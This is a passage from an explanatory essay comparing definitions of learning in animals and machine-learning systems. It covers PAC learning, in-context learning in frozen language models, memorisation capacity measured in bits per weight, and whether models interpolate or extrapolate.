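Johansson used the functional approach to test a reasoning program called OpenNARS for Applications. In one task, the program had to work out from feedback which of two stimuli to choose, and it came to choose correctly every time. In another, Johansson reversed the rule halfway through and the program adjusted. The program works by making logical inferences about sequences of events, and a rat's brain probably doesn't work in quite that way. The functional definition lets us say that both the program and a rat have learned without first settling how either does it.

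Johansson also separates the procedure from its effect. A researcher who gives a rat water for pressing a lever has carried out a conditioning procedure, but the rat has learned only if it then presses the lever more because of the water. AI developers often blur this distinction. For example, "We trained the model to be polite" describes what the developer did but not whether the model's behaviour changed as intended.

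De Houwer even suggests that one could regard evolution as learning by a species. On Carnap's criteria, a concept may depart from everyday use if it is fruitful enough, so this broad use of "learning" could be justified even though many readers will feel that the word has lost its meaning. *Evolutionary Connectionism* makes a case that the concept is fruitful, arguing that evolution and learning follow mathematically equivalent principles, so that results about one can apply to the other.

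### Improvement with experience

Computer scientists openly took the word "learning" from descriptions of people and animals. A 1959 paper by Arthur Samuel, an IBM engineer, about a program that played draughts was the first to use the phrase "machine learning", according to the roboticist Rodney Brooks in *Machine Learning Explained*. In its opening sentence, Samuel describes the computer as behaving in a way that we would call learning if a person or animal did it. Kodelja (2019) notes in *Is Machine Learning Real Learning?* that the paper does not define the field as one that gives computers the ability to learn "without being explicitly programmed", although many sources credit Samuel with that definition.

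Machine learning textbooks usually use the computer scientist Tom Mitchell's 1997 definition of learning. A program learns from experience E, with respect to a class of tasks T and a performance measure P, if its performance at T, as measured by P, improves with E. For a draughts program, T might be playing draughts, P the share of games it wins, and E games against itself. Mitchell thought the definition covered most of what people ordinarily call learning. "Experience" here can be just a file of examples and does not imply awareness.

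A machine made of matchboxes can meet this definition. Around 1960 the British researcher Donald Michie, who had little access to computers, built one that played noughts and crosses. Each of its 304 boxes represented a position on the board and held coloured beads that stood for possible moves. An operator found the box for the current position, took out a bead at random and made that move. If the machine lost, the operator threw away the beads taken out. After a draw, the operator put each bead back with one more of the same colour, and after a win, with three more. Successful moves therefore became more likely.

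The machine also shows why a claim of learning needs to specify E, T and P. Brooks reports that when two players move at random, the one who starts wins 59% of games. Michie's machine always started, so a 59% win rate against a random opponent would be no evidence of learning. Michie reported that the machine played quite well after only 220 games, but Brooks and others who simulated it saw much slower progress. Brooks suspects that Michie chose the training games carefully and then played rather loosely against the machine. If so, Michie and those who simulated his machine used different E and probably different T, and both results could be right.

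### Probably approximately correct learning

Tom Mitchell's definition does not specify how good a learner has to become, or require T to include any new cases. The computer scientist Leslie Valiant had already proposed a mathematical definition in 1984, now known as probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, that is stricter on both points.

*Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) describes a general set-up in which a learning system encounters situations that each have a correct label. The system is given the labels for only a set of examples, and has to find a rule that assigns an answer to every situation. Researchers call the average loss from a rule's answers its risk. If the loss is 1 for a mistake and 0 for a correct answer, the risk is the probability of a mistake.

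In PAC learning, the learner receives random examples and uses them to choose a rule, called a hypothesis. The hypothesis is approximately correct if its probability of error on new cases of the same kind is at most ε (epsilon). No method can guarantee this every time, because the examples might be unrepresentative, so Valiant required success only with probability at least 1 − δ (delta). A method learns a class of rules if it succeeds whichever rule in the class is the true one, however the cases are distributed and however small ε and δ are. The number of examples and the computing time must also stay within reasonable limits as the demands increase.

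For a finite set of hypotheses that includes the true rule, a standard result gives a number of examples that is always enough. The learner only has to choose a hypothesis that fits all of its examples, and the number of examples m has to satisfy

m ≥ (1/ε)(ln|H| + ln(1/δ))

where |H| is the number of hypotheses, ε is the highest acceptable error rate, δ is the acceptable chance of ending up with a worse one and ln is the natural logarithm.

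The proof starts with a bad hypothesis, meaning one with an error rate above ε. It gets a random example right with probability below 1 − ε, so the chance that it fits all m examples is below (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). There are at most |H| bad hypotheses, so the chance that any of them fits all the examples is at most |H| × e^(−εm). Requiring this bound to be at most δ and solving for m gives the formula.

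A simple spam filter might look for ten words, such as "prize" and "lottery". Each hypothesis is a blacklist containing some of the ten words, and the filter rejects a message if it contains any word on the list. Each word is either on the list or off it, so there are 2^10 = 1,024 possible lists. To get at most 5% error with 95% confidence, we add ln 1,024 (about 6.93) to ln 20 (about 3.00) and divide the sum by 0.05. The result is about 198.5, so 199 labelled messages are enough. With twenty words there are over a million possible lists, but the number of messages rises only to 338.

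The guarantee depends on the learner having a limited set of rules to choose from. Suppose the filter could store a separate classification for each of the 1,024 combinations of the ten words that a message might contain. It could then represent 2^1,024 different rules, and the formula would require 14,256 messages, about fourteen for every combination. The filter would hardly need to generalise, because the training messages would already include most of the common combinations.

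People usually choose the set of hypotheses. Michie worked out that many positions are rotations or reflections of each other; otherwise, his machine would have needed 2,201 boxes. Its task was much easier because it didn't have to discover this itself. The guarantee also assumes that later cases resemble the examples, but spammers try hard to make new spam look different.

*Machine Learning Beyond Statistical Consistency for Hybrid AI* (2026) proposes a definition of learning without approximation, in which a machine learns a target function if it succeeds in computing it, provided that the function exists. To succeed, the machine must produce the right outputs and derive them properly within a formal system. This brings learning close to mathematical proof, and makes it much less natural to say that a filter that is right 95% of the time has learned.

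### Four cases

The definitions can be compared on four simple cases. The first is a thermostat that switches the heating on below 20 degrees. The second is a table that stores 500 labelled emails and returns the stored label for any of them and "not spam" for everything else. The third is a spam filter trained on the same emails that picks out features that also occur in new ones. The fourth is a child who hears "cup" whenever a parent hands over a cup, and later fetches one on request.

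| Case | Behaviour changed by regularities | Changed potential (Lövdén and colleagues) | Improvement at T with E | PAC learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | No | No | No | No |
| Stored answers | Yes | Yes | For stored emails only | Only if there are few possible emails |
| Spam filter | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if its assumptions hold |
| Child and "cup" | Once behaviour changes | Possibly earlier | Yes | Its assumptions do not fit |

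The thermostat fails every definition in the table because it responds to a cold room in the same way on its first day and its thousandth. A thermostat that records when a household gets up and adjusts the heating to match would change its response with experience. Some older engineering definitions were looser. *Models of Learning Systems* (1978) quotes one under which a system learns if it responds acceptably within some time after its environment changes. An ordinary thermostat seems to qualify, which is a good reason to reject the definition.

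The definitions differ most clearly on the table of stored answers. Pairing emails with labels has changed how the table responds to those emails, so De Houwer and Hughes would have to call this learning. On Tom Mitchell's definition, the answer depends on the task, T. If T is labelling the 500 stored emails, the table has learned it perfectly, but if T is labelling next week's mail, the table has learned almost nothing. Samuel's draughts program shows that storage can still be useful. One version saved positions with their scores, and Kodelja quotes Samuel's report that it soon imitated master play in the opening but was always poor in the middle game. Opening positions recur from game to game, while most positions in the middle game are new.

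The spam filter passes every test, at least until the spam changes. But once its developer stops updating it, it has learned and is no longer learning, so a report that a product "learns" should make clear whether it is still learning or only did so in the past. Whether a language model with fixed weights can learn from its prompt is a harder version of the same question.

Under the functional definition, we can't say the child has learned the word until the child responds in some way, such as by glancing towards the cup. Lövdén and colleagues' definition allows that the child may have learned it earlier. PAC learning fits badly because parents don't choose examples at random and nobody has a list of all the meanings that "cup" might have for a child. This poor fit is a limit of the mathematics, so it gives us no reason to deny that the child has learned.

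*What is Learning?* treats learning as a matter of degree, which could soften these disagreements. An event is a better example of learning the more fully it involves a system changing its information or processing, in response to experience, in order to act more effectively later. On this view, the spam filter is probably a better example than the table, and the thermostat a very poor one.

These verdicts do not imply that the filter and the child learn in the same way. *The New Associationism* (2026) treats AI systems as a natural provisional model for human learning, since both learn to use language and recognise objects. But it also notes that AI systems train on vastly more data than any person encounters, use learning algorithms with no known biological counterpart and fail in ways that people do not.

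### Whether machine learning is "real" learning

Some researchers think all these definitions are too weak. In *Learning Ex Nihilo*, Bringsjord and Govindarajulu (2019) hold that an agent genuinely learns something only if it comes to know it, and they understand knowledge as justified true belief. To learn a proposition, the agent must believe it, be able to express a convincing justification for it, and be right. The researchers conclude that most of what AI researchers call learning is "nothing of the sort".

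Kodelja also discusses an earlier paper by the same two researchers and two colleagues, which sets a stricter standard for mathematics. By this standard, an agent has really learned a function such as squaring only if it understands the function's definition, produces the correct output for every whole number and proves that its outputs are correct. The four researchers concluded in 2018 that no existing form of machine learning met these conditions. Machine-learning systems can now write proofs, so the last condition excludes fewer of them than it did then.

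A high standard has some merit. A mathematics teacher whose pupil had memorised a list of squares would still want to know whether the pupil grasped what squaring is. Similarly, someone who relies on a model for advice may care whether it has good grounds for its answers.

Kodelja replies that "real learning" can mean either learning that actually occurs, rather than only appearing to, or the highest form of human learning, in which a person understands what they have learned and acquires a justified true belief. Machine learning may be real learning in the first sense even if it isn't in the second. Kodelja argues that Samuel's program, which stored positions, was already learning at the level of human rote learning, and that the same must then be true of more advanced programs.

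A functionalist can also point out that a two-year-old who fetches a cup on request cannot give a convincing justification for thinking that "cup" means cup. By the standard of justified true belief, the child has not genuinely learned the word. The standard does not fit skills very well either, since learning to play the piano mainly means gaining an ability. People can also learn falsehoods. Kodelja cites the philosopher Israel Scheffler, who held that learning that something is so involves coming to believe it, and that this amounts to knowledge only if the belief is also true and well supported.

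These cases count strongly against making justified true belief a condition of all learning. However, the functionalist definition of learning is fairly easy to satisfy. If a company announces that its model "has learned chemistry" and means it in Tom Mitchell's sense, we know only that the model's score on some chemistry tasks rose with training.

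## Whether a frozen model learns from its prompt

A language model often gets better at a task when the user puts a few examples in the prompt, although its weights don't change and the improvement ends with the conversation. Researchers call this in-context learning. *Nested Learning* (2025) traces the term to a 2020 paper by Tom Brown and colleagues. They used it to mean a model's ability to infer and carry out a new task from its context alone, using what it acquired in pretraining, its initial training on text.

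The following prompt shows the effect. It is modelled on those that *From Copying to Composition* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gave to 17 models.

```
small tave = tave-ri
big drusk = drusk-ka
one prin = prin-su
many zeb = zeb-el
small one gorv = gorv-ri-su
small many plim = plim-ri-el
big one thack = thack-ka-su
big many snoy =
```

The answer is "snoy-ka-el", because "-ka" goes with "big" and "-el" with "many". These rules were made up for this prompt, so a model cannot have memorised them. If the model completes the last line correctly when given the other seven, and usually fails without them, it succeeded because of those seven lines.

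A prompt affects a frozen model's output by changing its activations, the numbers its layers compute while processing a text. *Comparing the Learning Dynamics of In-Context Learning and Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (Confavreux, Singh and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with fine-tuning, in which developers train a model further, changing its weights.

A sceptic can argue that the model is only reacting, because the same eight lines will produce the same probabilities tomorrow. On this view, the whole prompt is one stimulus. Someone who calls the effect learning treats the first seven lines as experience and the eighth as a test. Both descriptions fit the facts, and the choice between them depends on whether "the system" means the model alone or the model plus the conversation text, since only the second has changed by line eight.

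### A test against the formal definition

Valiant's PAC definition limits a learner's errors but not how the learner works. De Wynter (2025), in *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, therefore argues that in-context learning fits the definition mathematically, with the frozen model plus its examples as the learner. De Wynter also wants the error to stay low under distribution shift, when the new cases come from a different distribution than the examples. Valiant's definition assumes that both come from the same distribution, so a method can satisfy it and still fail de Wynter's test.

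To see how well models do in practice, de Wynter tested GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Mixtral 8x7B and Phi-3.5 MoE on nine tasks, with 0 to 100 examples, and collected 1.89 million predictions per model. Eight tasks needed a yes-or-no answer, such as whether a string of digits has an even number of zeros, whether a string contains "abcabb" or whether a list of moves solves a maze. In the ninth, the model had to calculate the balance left in a vending machine.

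Models might have seen such puzzles in training, so de Wynter generated new data at random, mostly from artificial symbols. De Wynter also gave 5% of the items the wrong label, so a model that had worked out the rule would score about 95%. To check the effect of wording, de Wynter replaced the instructions in some prompts with nonsense about creatures such as "zumpuses". With enough examples, the change often made little difference. On the zeros task, the best average accuracy was 80% with either kind of prompt, and on the "abcabb" task it was 92% with nonsense and 94% without. On full maze solutions, models did worse with the nonsense prompts, at 54% against 63%.

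In seven of the nine tasks, average accuracy peaked at 50 or 100 examples, far more than the handful people usually supply. Results differed widely between similar tasks. A very simple machine that reads its input once and has a fixed number of states can solve both the "abcabb" task and the maze task. The models' best averages were 94% on "abcabb" and 63% on the maze, where guessing gives about 50% on each. On the vending machine balance they reached only 16%. A small conventional network trained on 2,000 examples got 95% on the zeros task.

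De Wynter then made the test cases less and less like the examples. For instance, the average string in the "abcabb" task grew from 40 to 179 characters. Accuracy fell with every main style of prompt, though for most styles only by a few points on average. It fell nearly three times as steeply with chain-of-thought prompts, in which the examples include worked steps. De Wynter concludes that the models rely more on statistical regularities in the prompt than on the relations that define the task, and that in-context learning is a real form of learning but not a robust one.

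The four models date from 2023 and 2024, and the study left out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. De Wynter expected reasoning models to do better. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to what current models can do, but the argument that in-context learning fits the definition doesn't depend on those figures.

### Whether ordinary training does better

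Weak results under distribution shift would be a good reason to withhold the word "learning" only if ordinary training did better. Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, compared training with prompting on 18 open models with between 0.5 and 13 billion weights. They invented small languages, each made up of the strings a particular grammar can generate, and supplied the same strings either as training data or in a prompt. The score is roughly the chance that a model gives a grammatical string a higher probability than a string with a single error, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

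Every model scored above 0.99 after fine-tuning on 512 examples. In-context learning varied much more, with average scores for the model families ranging from 0.59 to 0.78 with up to 32 examples, the most that some models had room for. When both methods had the same number of examples, fine-tuning still did better in most models.

But when Ghosh and colleagues changed some of the grammar's rules after giving the examples, the two methods did about equally well, and both worked only on the language closest to the original. Fine-tuning generalised better on a dataset of ordinary English, although the researchers suspect that some models had already seen it. De Wynter's conventional classifiers also got worse under distribution shift on every task except the zeros task. If being brittle means that in-context learning isn't learning, then much ordinary machine learning probably isn't learning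 either.

A more specific weakness is that in-context learning depended heavily on which tokens made up the language, even when the grammar was the same. It did worst with tokens that had rarely appeared in pretraining. The choice of symbols would not affect a learner that had picked up only the grammar.

### Recognising a task or learning it

Examples may help a model in another way, by showing which of many familiar tasks the user wants. Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023), in *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*, worked this idea out in the first PAC framework for frozen models. They assume that pretraining text is a mixture of many tasks, with nothing to mark which passage belongs to which. A prompt then changes the probability of each task according to

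P(task | examples) ∝ P(task) × P(examples | task)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". Suppose two tasks are equally likely at first, and each example is three times as probable under one as under the other. After five independent examples, the odds are 3^5, or 243 to 1. Wies and colleagues proved that a reasonable number of examples is enough if, among other conditions, no task is too rare in pretraining and the tasks are different enough to tell apart.

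They concluded that in-context learning in this setting is more about identifying a task than learning it, much as a card player who watches three tricks and recognises whist is identifying a game they learned long ago. As evidence, they cite experiments in which random labels on the examples hardly reduced performance.

Invented labels make a better test. If a prompt marks favourable film reviews "foo" and unfavourable ones "bar", the model has to learn the pairing from the examples, even if it already knows how to judge reviews. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) distinguishes task recognition from task learning, and describes experiments with meaningless or swapped labels as requiring task learning. According to *Illusion or Algorithm?* (2025), small models depended heavily on the usual meanings of labels, but large ones could use unrelated labels. Task recognition can therefore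 explain only part of what large models do with examples.

### Copying an example or applying the rule

A model can also use new information in a prompt without combining it correctly. In the prompt above, the example closest to the last line is "big one thack", which ends in "-ka-su". A model that copies those endings will answer "snoy-ka-su". In ordinary tests, copying and applying the rule often give the same answer, so either can produce a high score.

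Yang and colleagues compared the probabilities that each model gave to the copied answer and the correct one. Six of the 17 models put at least 70% of the two answers' combined probability on the copied answer, eight put at most 30% on it, and three were in between. When the models had to write the answer, the six that favored copying were right on at most 5% of prompts, and the eight that favored the correct answer were right on 30% to 93%. Size doesn't explain the difference, since Pythia-12B copied while Qwen3-1.7B, with about a seventh as many weights, followed the rule.

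The researchers also blocked the flow of information from individual words to the point where the model produces its answer. In Pythia-2.8B, blocking the ending of the closest example made the correct answer the more probable one. In Qwen3-8B, blocking the word that named the requested value ("many" in our prompt) made the copied answer more probable. The two models' answers therefore depended mainly on different parts of the prompt.

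Both groups of models satisfy the functional definition of learning if regularities in the earlier lines changed their answers, but only the second group applied the rule to a new combination. This was one artificial task, tested on models of at most 13 billion weights, and a model that copies in this task may not copy in another.

### Context as a temporary change of weights

Some researchers think a prompt has much the same effect as a small amount of training. *Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) gives an exact mathematical version of this idea for transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Each block of a transformer has an attention layer, which combines information from different tokens, and a small network, which then processes the result.

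Let x be the token being processed and C the context before it. The attention layer produces a list of numbers, A(x) without the context and A(C, x) with it. The small network begins by multiplying this list by a table of weights, W. Its first result is therefore W·A(x) without the context and W·A(C, x) with it. Dherin and colleagues ask what change in the weights, ΔW, would give the second result even if the context were missing. It has to satisfy

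(W + ΔW)·A(x) = W·A(C, x)

and the smallest change that does so is

ΔW = W·(A(C, x) − A(x))·A(x)ᵀ / ‖A(x)‖²

where ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row and ‖A(x)‖² is the sum of their squares. With single numbers instead of lists, suppose that W is 2, A(x) is 3 and A(C, x) is 4.5. With the context, the result is 2 × 4.5 = 9. The formula gives a weight change of 2 × 1.5 × 3 / 9 = 1, and (2 + 1) × 3 is also 9.

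The computer processes the context in the normal way and never makes this change to the weights. The altered weights are the ones that would have produced the same output without the context. The required change also differs from one token to the next, so in general no single new set of weights can replace a prompt exactly. In a small transformer, Dherin and colleagues approximated the effect of a context with one fixed change, and the approximation improved as they used more queries to calculate it.

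The formula holds for any prompt and almost any weights, including those of an untrained network. The prompt "Good morning" amounts to a temporary weight change just as seven lines of examples do, so the equivalence alone does not show that a model has learned anything. The experiments are better evidence of learning. In transformers trained to fit straight-line relationships between numbers, the implied weight changes pointed in much the same direction as those from fine-tuning on the same examples, and reduced errors similarly.

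That may not hold for other tasks. *Relational reasoning and inductive bias in transformers and large language models* (2025) found that models pretrained on a copying task developed parts that find an earlier match and copy what followed it, while models pretrained on straight-line relationships did not, so "in-context learning" probably covers several processes.

### Three systems and the same examples

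Suppose a user gives a model the seven example lines on Monday, and the model then completes new words correctly. On Tuesday the user opens a new conversation with the same model, which has no record of Monday's conversation. A second user gives the same lines to an agent, a model whose software lets it write notes to a file and read them at the start of each session. The table shows whether each system has learned the endings.

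| Definition | Model, later on Monday | Same model, Tuesday | Agent with notes, Tuesday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour changed by regularities | Yes, if the conversation is part of the system | No | Yes, if the notes change its answers |
| Lasting inner change | No | No | Yes for the agent, no for the model inside it |
| Changed potential | Yes, if the conversation is part of the system | No | Yes, if the notes are part of the system |
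| Improvement at T with E | Yes | No | Yes, if its score stays higher |
| PAC learning | Yes, if errors on new words are reliably rare | No | Yes, on the same condition |

People also forget things, and we still say they learned them, which is a fair objection to the second column. Under most of these definitions, it is reasonable to say of the model that "it learned the endings on Monday and lost them". But people usually forget gradually and relearn faster, while the frozen model loses everything at once and needs just as many examples the second time. De Wynter sets aside some psychological theories that require a learner to store knowledge and retrieve it later, because in-context learning does not meet that requirement.

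The agent has kept something, but its notes may only list Monday's answers, which wouldn't help with a new word. A mistake in the notes would also affect every later session. A researcher can find out what the notes contribute by deleting them and asking the same questions again.

A company that says its product "learns from users" could mean any of at least three things, and should say which:

- "It adapts to examples within a conversation and keeps nothing afterwards."
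- "It saves notes about you and reads them in later sessions."
- "We use customers' conversations to train future versions."

Under the first description, a user who corrects a mistake on Monday will have to correct it again on Tuesday. Under the second, the correction may last, but only for that user. Under the third, the correction could eventually change the answers other people get, and so could a confidential lease the user pasted in.

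## Memorising and generalising

If a confidential lease is in a model's training data, the model may reproduce whole clauses from it, or it may only get a little better at drafting leases for other people. Reproducing the clauses would be memorisation, meaning success that depends on storing particular training items. Drafting better leases would be generalisation, meaning success on new cases. Researchers who find "understanding" too vague often argue about memorisation instead. In *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, the philosopher David Freeborn calls such arguments "proxy battles" over understanding. Another is over whether models can extrapolate beyond their training data or only interpolate within it.

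Replacing "understanding" with "memorising" and "generalising" makes sense, because someone who understands long division can do sums they have never seen, while someone who has memorised fifty answers cannot. But it only helps if the new words have clearer definitions.

### Memorisation as a failure to compress

Freeborn makes memorisation precise with an idea called minimum description length. Anyone who has found a regularity in some data can describe the data more briefly than by listing it. A hypothesis H has found structure in data D if

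L(H) + L(D|H) < L(D)

where L(H) is the number of bits needed to write down the hypothesis, L(D|H) is the number still needed to recover the data once we have the hypothesis, and L(D) is the length of a plain list.

Take all 1,024 strings of ten 0s and 1s, each with a label for whether its number of 1s is even or odd. A list of the labels takes one bit per string, so 1,024 bits. Suppose that we can write the rule "count the 1s and check whether the total is even" in 50 bits, but 1% of the labels in the data are wrong. We then also have to record the exceptions. An efficient code for this needs an average of

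−0.01 × log₂ 0.01 − 0.99 × log₂ 0.99 ≈ 0.081 bits

per label, or about 83 bits for all 1,024. The total is 133 bits, about an eighth of the length of the list.

A lookup table saves nothing, because it is the list. If we choose the labels by tossing a coin, a cleverer rule almost certainly won't save much either. There are 2^1,024 possible sets of labels but fewer than 2^924 descriptions shorter than 924 bits, so the chance of saving more than 100 bits is below one in 2^100.

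This is clearer than most definitions of understanding, but part of it is arbitrary, because the 50 bits depend on the language in which we write the rule. L(H) is also hard to determine for a neural network. If we count 16 bits for every weight, a network with a million weights takes 16 million bits to describe, even if it only checks whether a number is odd or even. Measuring how much information the weights actually hold would be more useful, and researchers have recently begun to do this.

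### Compressing the wrong thing

A model can also compress its data by using a regularity that has little to do with its task. Suppose a collection contains 500 photographs of cows, nearly all on grass, and 500 of camels, nearly all on sand. A list of the labels takes 1,000 bits. The rule "grass means cow" might take 60 bits and be wrong for 5% of the photographs. Recording the exceptions adds about 286 bits, for a total of about 346. A rule about the shape of the animals might take 300 bits and be wrong for 2%, for a total of about 441 bits including the exceptions. Both rules pass the test of compressing the labels, but the background rule compresses them more.

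The background rule would also do well on new photographs from the same source, so it generalises in the usual sense, but it would fail on a photograph of a cow on a beach. François Chollet's textbook *Deep Learning with Python* gives a similar example, in which a model trained on the photo collection ImageNet classifies a leopard-print sofa as a leopard.

Freeborn describes such a model as compressing "noise rather than signal". That doesn't seem quite right, since cows and grass do tend to appear together in the photographs, though grass isn't what makes an animal a cow. Freeborn's robustness test deals with the problem better. A researcher changes features that should not matter, such as the background or the lighting, keeps the features that determine the right answer, and checks whether the model's prediction stays the same.

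The background rule fails this test. But somebody has to decide which features should not matter, and that depends on the target. The grass does matter for a model that is supposed to identify habitats. Using the test therefore requires deciding what the model is supposed to understand.

### Experiments that changed the picture

Statistical learning theory once led many researchers to expect that very large networks would mostly memorise. A network with more weights than training examples has room to store every example separately, like the spam filter that stores a separate classification for each combination of words.

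Freeborn recounts how Zhang and colleagues showed in 2017 that this expectation was wrong. Networks with millions of weights could fit completely random labels, yet the same kind of network generalised well when the labels were real. So a network large enough to memorise its training data can also generalise. The PAC formula still held, since it never implied that learning from fewer examples would fail, but it couldn't explain why the networks generalised so well.

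Researchers then described a pattern called double descent. As a network gets larger, its error on test data first falls, then rises around the size at which the network can just fit all its training data, then falls again. The older theory predicted the fall and the rise but not the second fall. A common explanation is that training tends to find simpler solutions when many fit the data.

In 2022 Power and colleagues reported "grokking", in which a network gets nearly all its training examples right early on but does well on new ones only after much more training. They used modular arithmetic, which keeps only the remainder after division by a fixed number. If that number is 7, 3 ÷ 5 is 2, because 2 × 5 is 10 and 10 leaves a remainder of 3.

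In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) explain grokking, in which a model memorises its training data first and generalises later, by comparing how quickly models do each. They trained small transformers on half of all possible divisions for a given prime number and tested them on the other half. To time memorisation alone, they trained the same models on random answers. By their fitted formula, a dataset that fills half of a model's capacity takes about 3,100 passes to memorise, and one that fills a tenth takes about 37. Larger models therefore memorise the same data much faster, but their time to generalise falls less steeply with size. This is why large models grok, while smaller ones generalise straight away even when they have room to memorise the data.

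The point where the two times cross predicted only roughly where grokking began. But the formulas also implied that no size of model would grok consistently for primes above about 168, and none of the sizes that Song and Ye tried did so at 197 or 199.

One of their results is close to a direct application of the description-length test. For the prime 113, there are 6,328 training examples, and a list of the answers would take about 43,000 bits. Song and Ye estimate that their models can store 0.785 bits per weight, so a model would need about 55,000 weights to hold the list. The smallest models that got nearly all the training and test examples right had slightly fewer weights than that. They could hardly have stored every answer separately, so they had probably encoded the answers in a shorter form.

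### How much a language model stores

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measure how much of a passage a model has memorised by how much further the passage can be compressed using that model than using a reference model that captures only the general patterns in such text. They reject the obvious operational definition, that a model has memorised a passage if someone can get the model to produce it, because a model that gives the 31 digits of 2^100 may have stored them or calculated them.

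Morris and colleagues first used random sequences of 64 tokens, because these contain no patterns to generalise. Each token came from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it takes 11 bits to record without a model. If a trained model gives the right token a probability of one half, recording it takes one bit, and the model has saved 10. They added up the savings and trained each model on larger and larger datasets until the total stopped rising. The models had up to 20 million weights and stored on average 3.5 bits per weight. Using 32 bits instead of 16 for each weight raised this only to 3.8, so most of the extra bits were not used to store data.

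Other researchers have measured storage in different ways. According to *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), Allen-Zhu and Li used invented facts. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) reports that the result depends on how often a model sees each fact. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) examines adapters, small sets of extra weights that developers train on top of a frozen model. In *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026), Nguyen, Norman and Reddy used random strings of 0s and 1s and counted a string as memorised once a model predicted 90% of it correctly.

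| Source | What the models stored | Bits per weight |
|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | Random tokens | 3.5 to 3.8 |
| *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* | Training sequences, in a small model's adapter | 2.0 to 3.4 |
| *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* | Facts | 2 after 1,000 exposures to each fact, 1 after 100 |
| Song and Ye | Random labels | 0.785 |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Random 0s and 1s | 0.5 to 1 |

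The figures differ by a factor of about seven, so "capacity" depends a good deal on the material, the length of training and the method of counting. Even the highest figures leave little room for storing whole training sets. Meta trained a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens. If 3.6 bits per weight also holds for a model of that size, it can store about 29 billion bits, or one bit for every 520 tokens, which is too little to hold most of its training data.

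But this is an average, and a model may store some texts almost completely. Nguyen and colleagues cite findings that commercial language models reproduce much of the first Harry Potter book word for word when given its opening words. A famous book probably appears many times in the training data, in copies and quotations. Morris and colleagues removed duplicates from the ordinary text they used. With very small training sets, their models could complete every training passage from its first 32 tokens. As the training set grew, the success rate fell until it almost matched the rate for passages the models had never seen. Completing a training passage was then no longer evidence that a model had stored it.

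Morris and colleagues also found that the peak in double descent came when the dataset was about as large as the model's capacity. They mention a theory that a model generalises because it has run out of capacity and has to share information between examples. That can't be the whole explanation, because Song and Ye's smaller models generalised immediately, while they still had spare capacity.

Memorising and generalising can overlap. Nguyen and colleagues trained models on one set of random strings and then replaced it with another. The models memorised the second set faster than the first, although the two had nothing in common, and the largest one-layer model learned some of the new strings after seeing them once. That model had stored particular strings and also acquired a general ability to store strings of that kind.

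### Interpolation and extrapolation

Loosely speaking, a model interpolates when it handles a case that lies between its training examples, and extrapolates when it handles one that lies beyond them. Many critics say deep learning can only interpolate, but *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) reports finding no definition of either word in the machine-learning literature.

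That paper proposed a definition based on the convex hull, which is the set of all weighted averages of the training points. For points on a sheet of paper, the hull is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. A prediction is interpolation if the new case lies inside the hull and extrapolation if it lies outside.

*Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) uses the same definition and shows that new data almost never lie inside the hull when each case consists of many numbers. An image of 28 by 28 pixels, for example, is a point in a space of 784 dimensions. If points are spread evenly through a ball in d dimensions, enclosing a new one takes roughly 2^(d/2)/d training points when d is large, or about 11 trillion for 100 dimensions.

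Balestriero and colleagues found the same with real photographs. A trained network summarises each ImageNet photograph in 512 numbers. When they used 10 of these numbers, 90% of the test photographs lay inside the hull of the training photographs. With 30 numbers, 1% did. By this definition, image models extrapolate almost every time, including when they are right, so the claim that they can only interpolate is false.

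Chollet uses "interpolation" differently. In *Fundamentals of machine learning*, a chapter of the same Manning textbook, interpolation takes place on a manifold, a lower-dimensional surface on which natural data lie. Averaging two images of handwritten digits pixel by pixel usually does not produce a digit. Interpolating on the manifold gradually changes one digit into the other, and every intermediate image is a valid digit.

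The two definitions can classify the same prediction in opposite ways. Suppose all the data lie on a circle of radius 1, with training points 10 degrees apart. Predicting at a new point on the circle, halfway between two neighbours, counts as interpolation under Chollet's definition, because the point lies between known points on the curve. Under the other definition it counts as extrapolation, because the point is outside the hull of the training points. The hull is a polygon with 36 straight sides, and the middle of each side is 0.996 from the centre, while the new point is at a distance of 1. The classifications are reversed for the centre of the circle, which is inside the hull but far from the curve.

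Whether a number lies inside the hull also depends on how the data are written. Freeborn describes an experiment in which the psychologist Gary Marcus trained a small network on even numbers to return whatever number it received. It worked for other even numbers nearby but gave nonsense for odd ones, which Marcus took to be a failure to extrapolate. As a quantity, 7 lies between 6 and 8 and so inside the hull, but in binary every even number ends in 0, so 7 (111) lies outside the hull of any set of even numbers.

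Freeborn thinks both definitions are probably right about most predictions, which lie outside the hull but close to the manifold. Chollet's version seems more relevant to whether a model will work, but nobody can draw the manifold for English prose or for mathematics. If we decide that a case was on the manifold only after seeing the model handle it, no success could count against the claim that models only interpolate.

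### "It only recombines its training data"

*Deep Learning with Python* describes a language model as an "interpolative database" that is "helpless" when shown something with no direct equivalent in its training data. It gives the example of ChatGPT, which in the months after its release answered that 10 kilos of steel weigh the same as one kilo of feathers. That answer would be correct for a well-known trick question in which both weights are one kilo.

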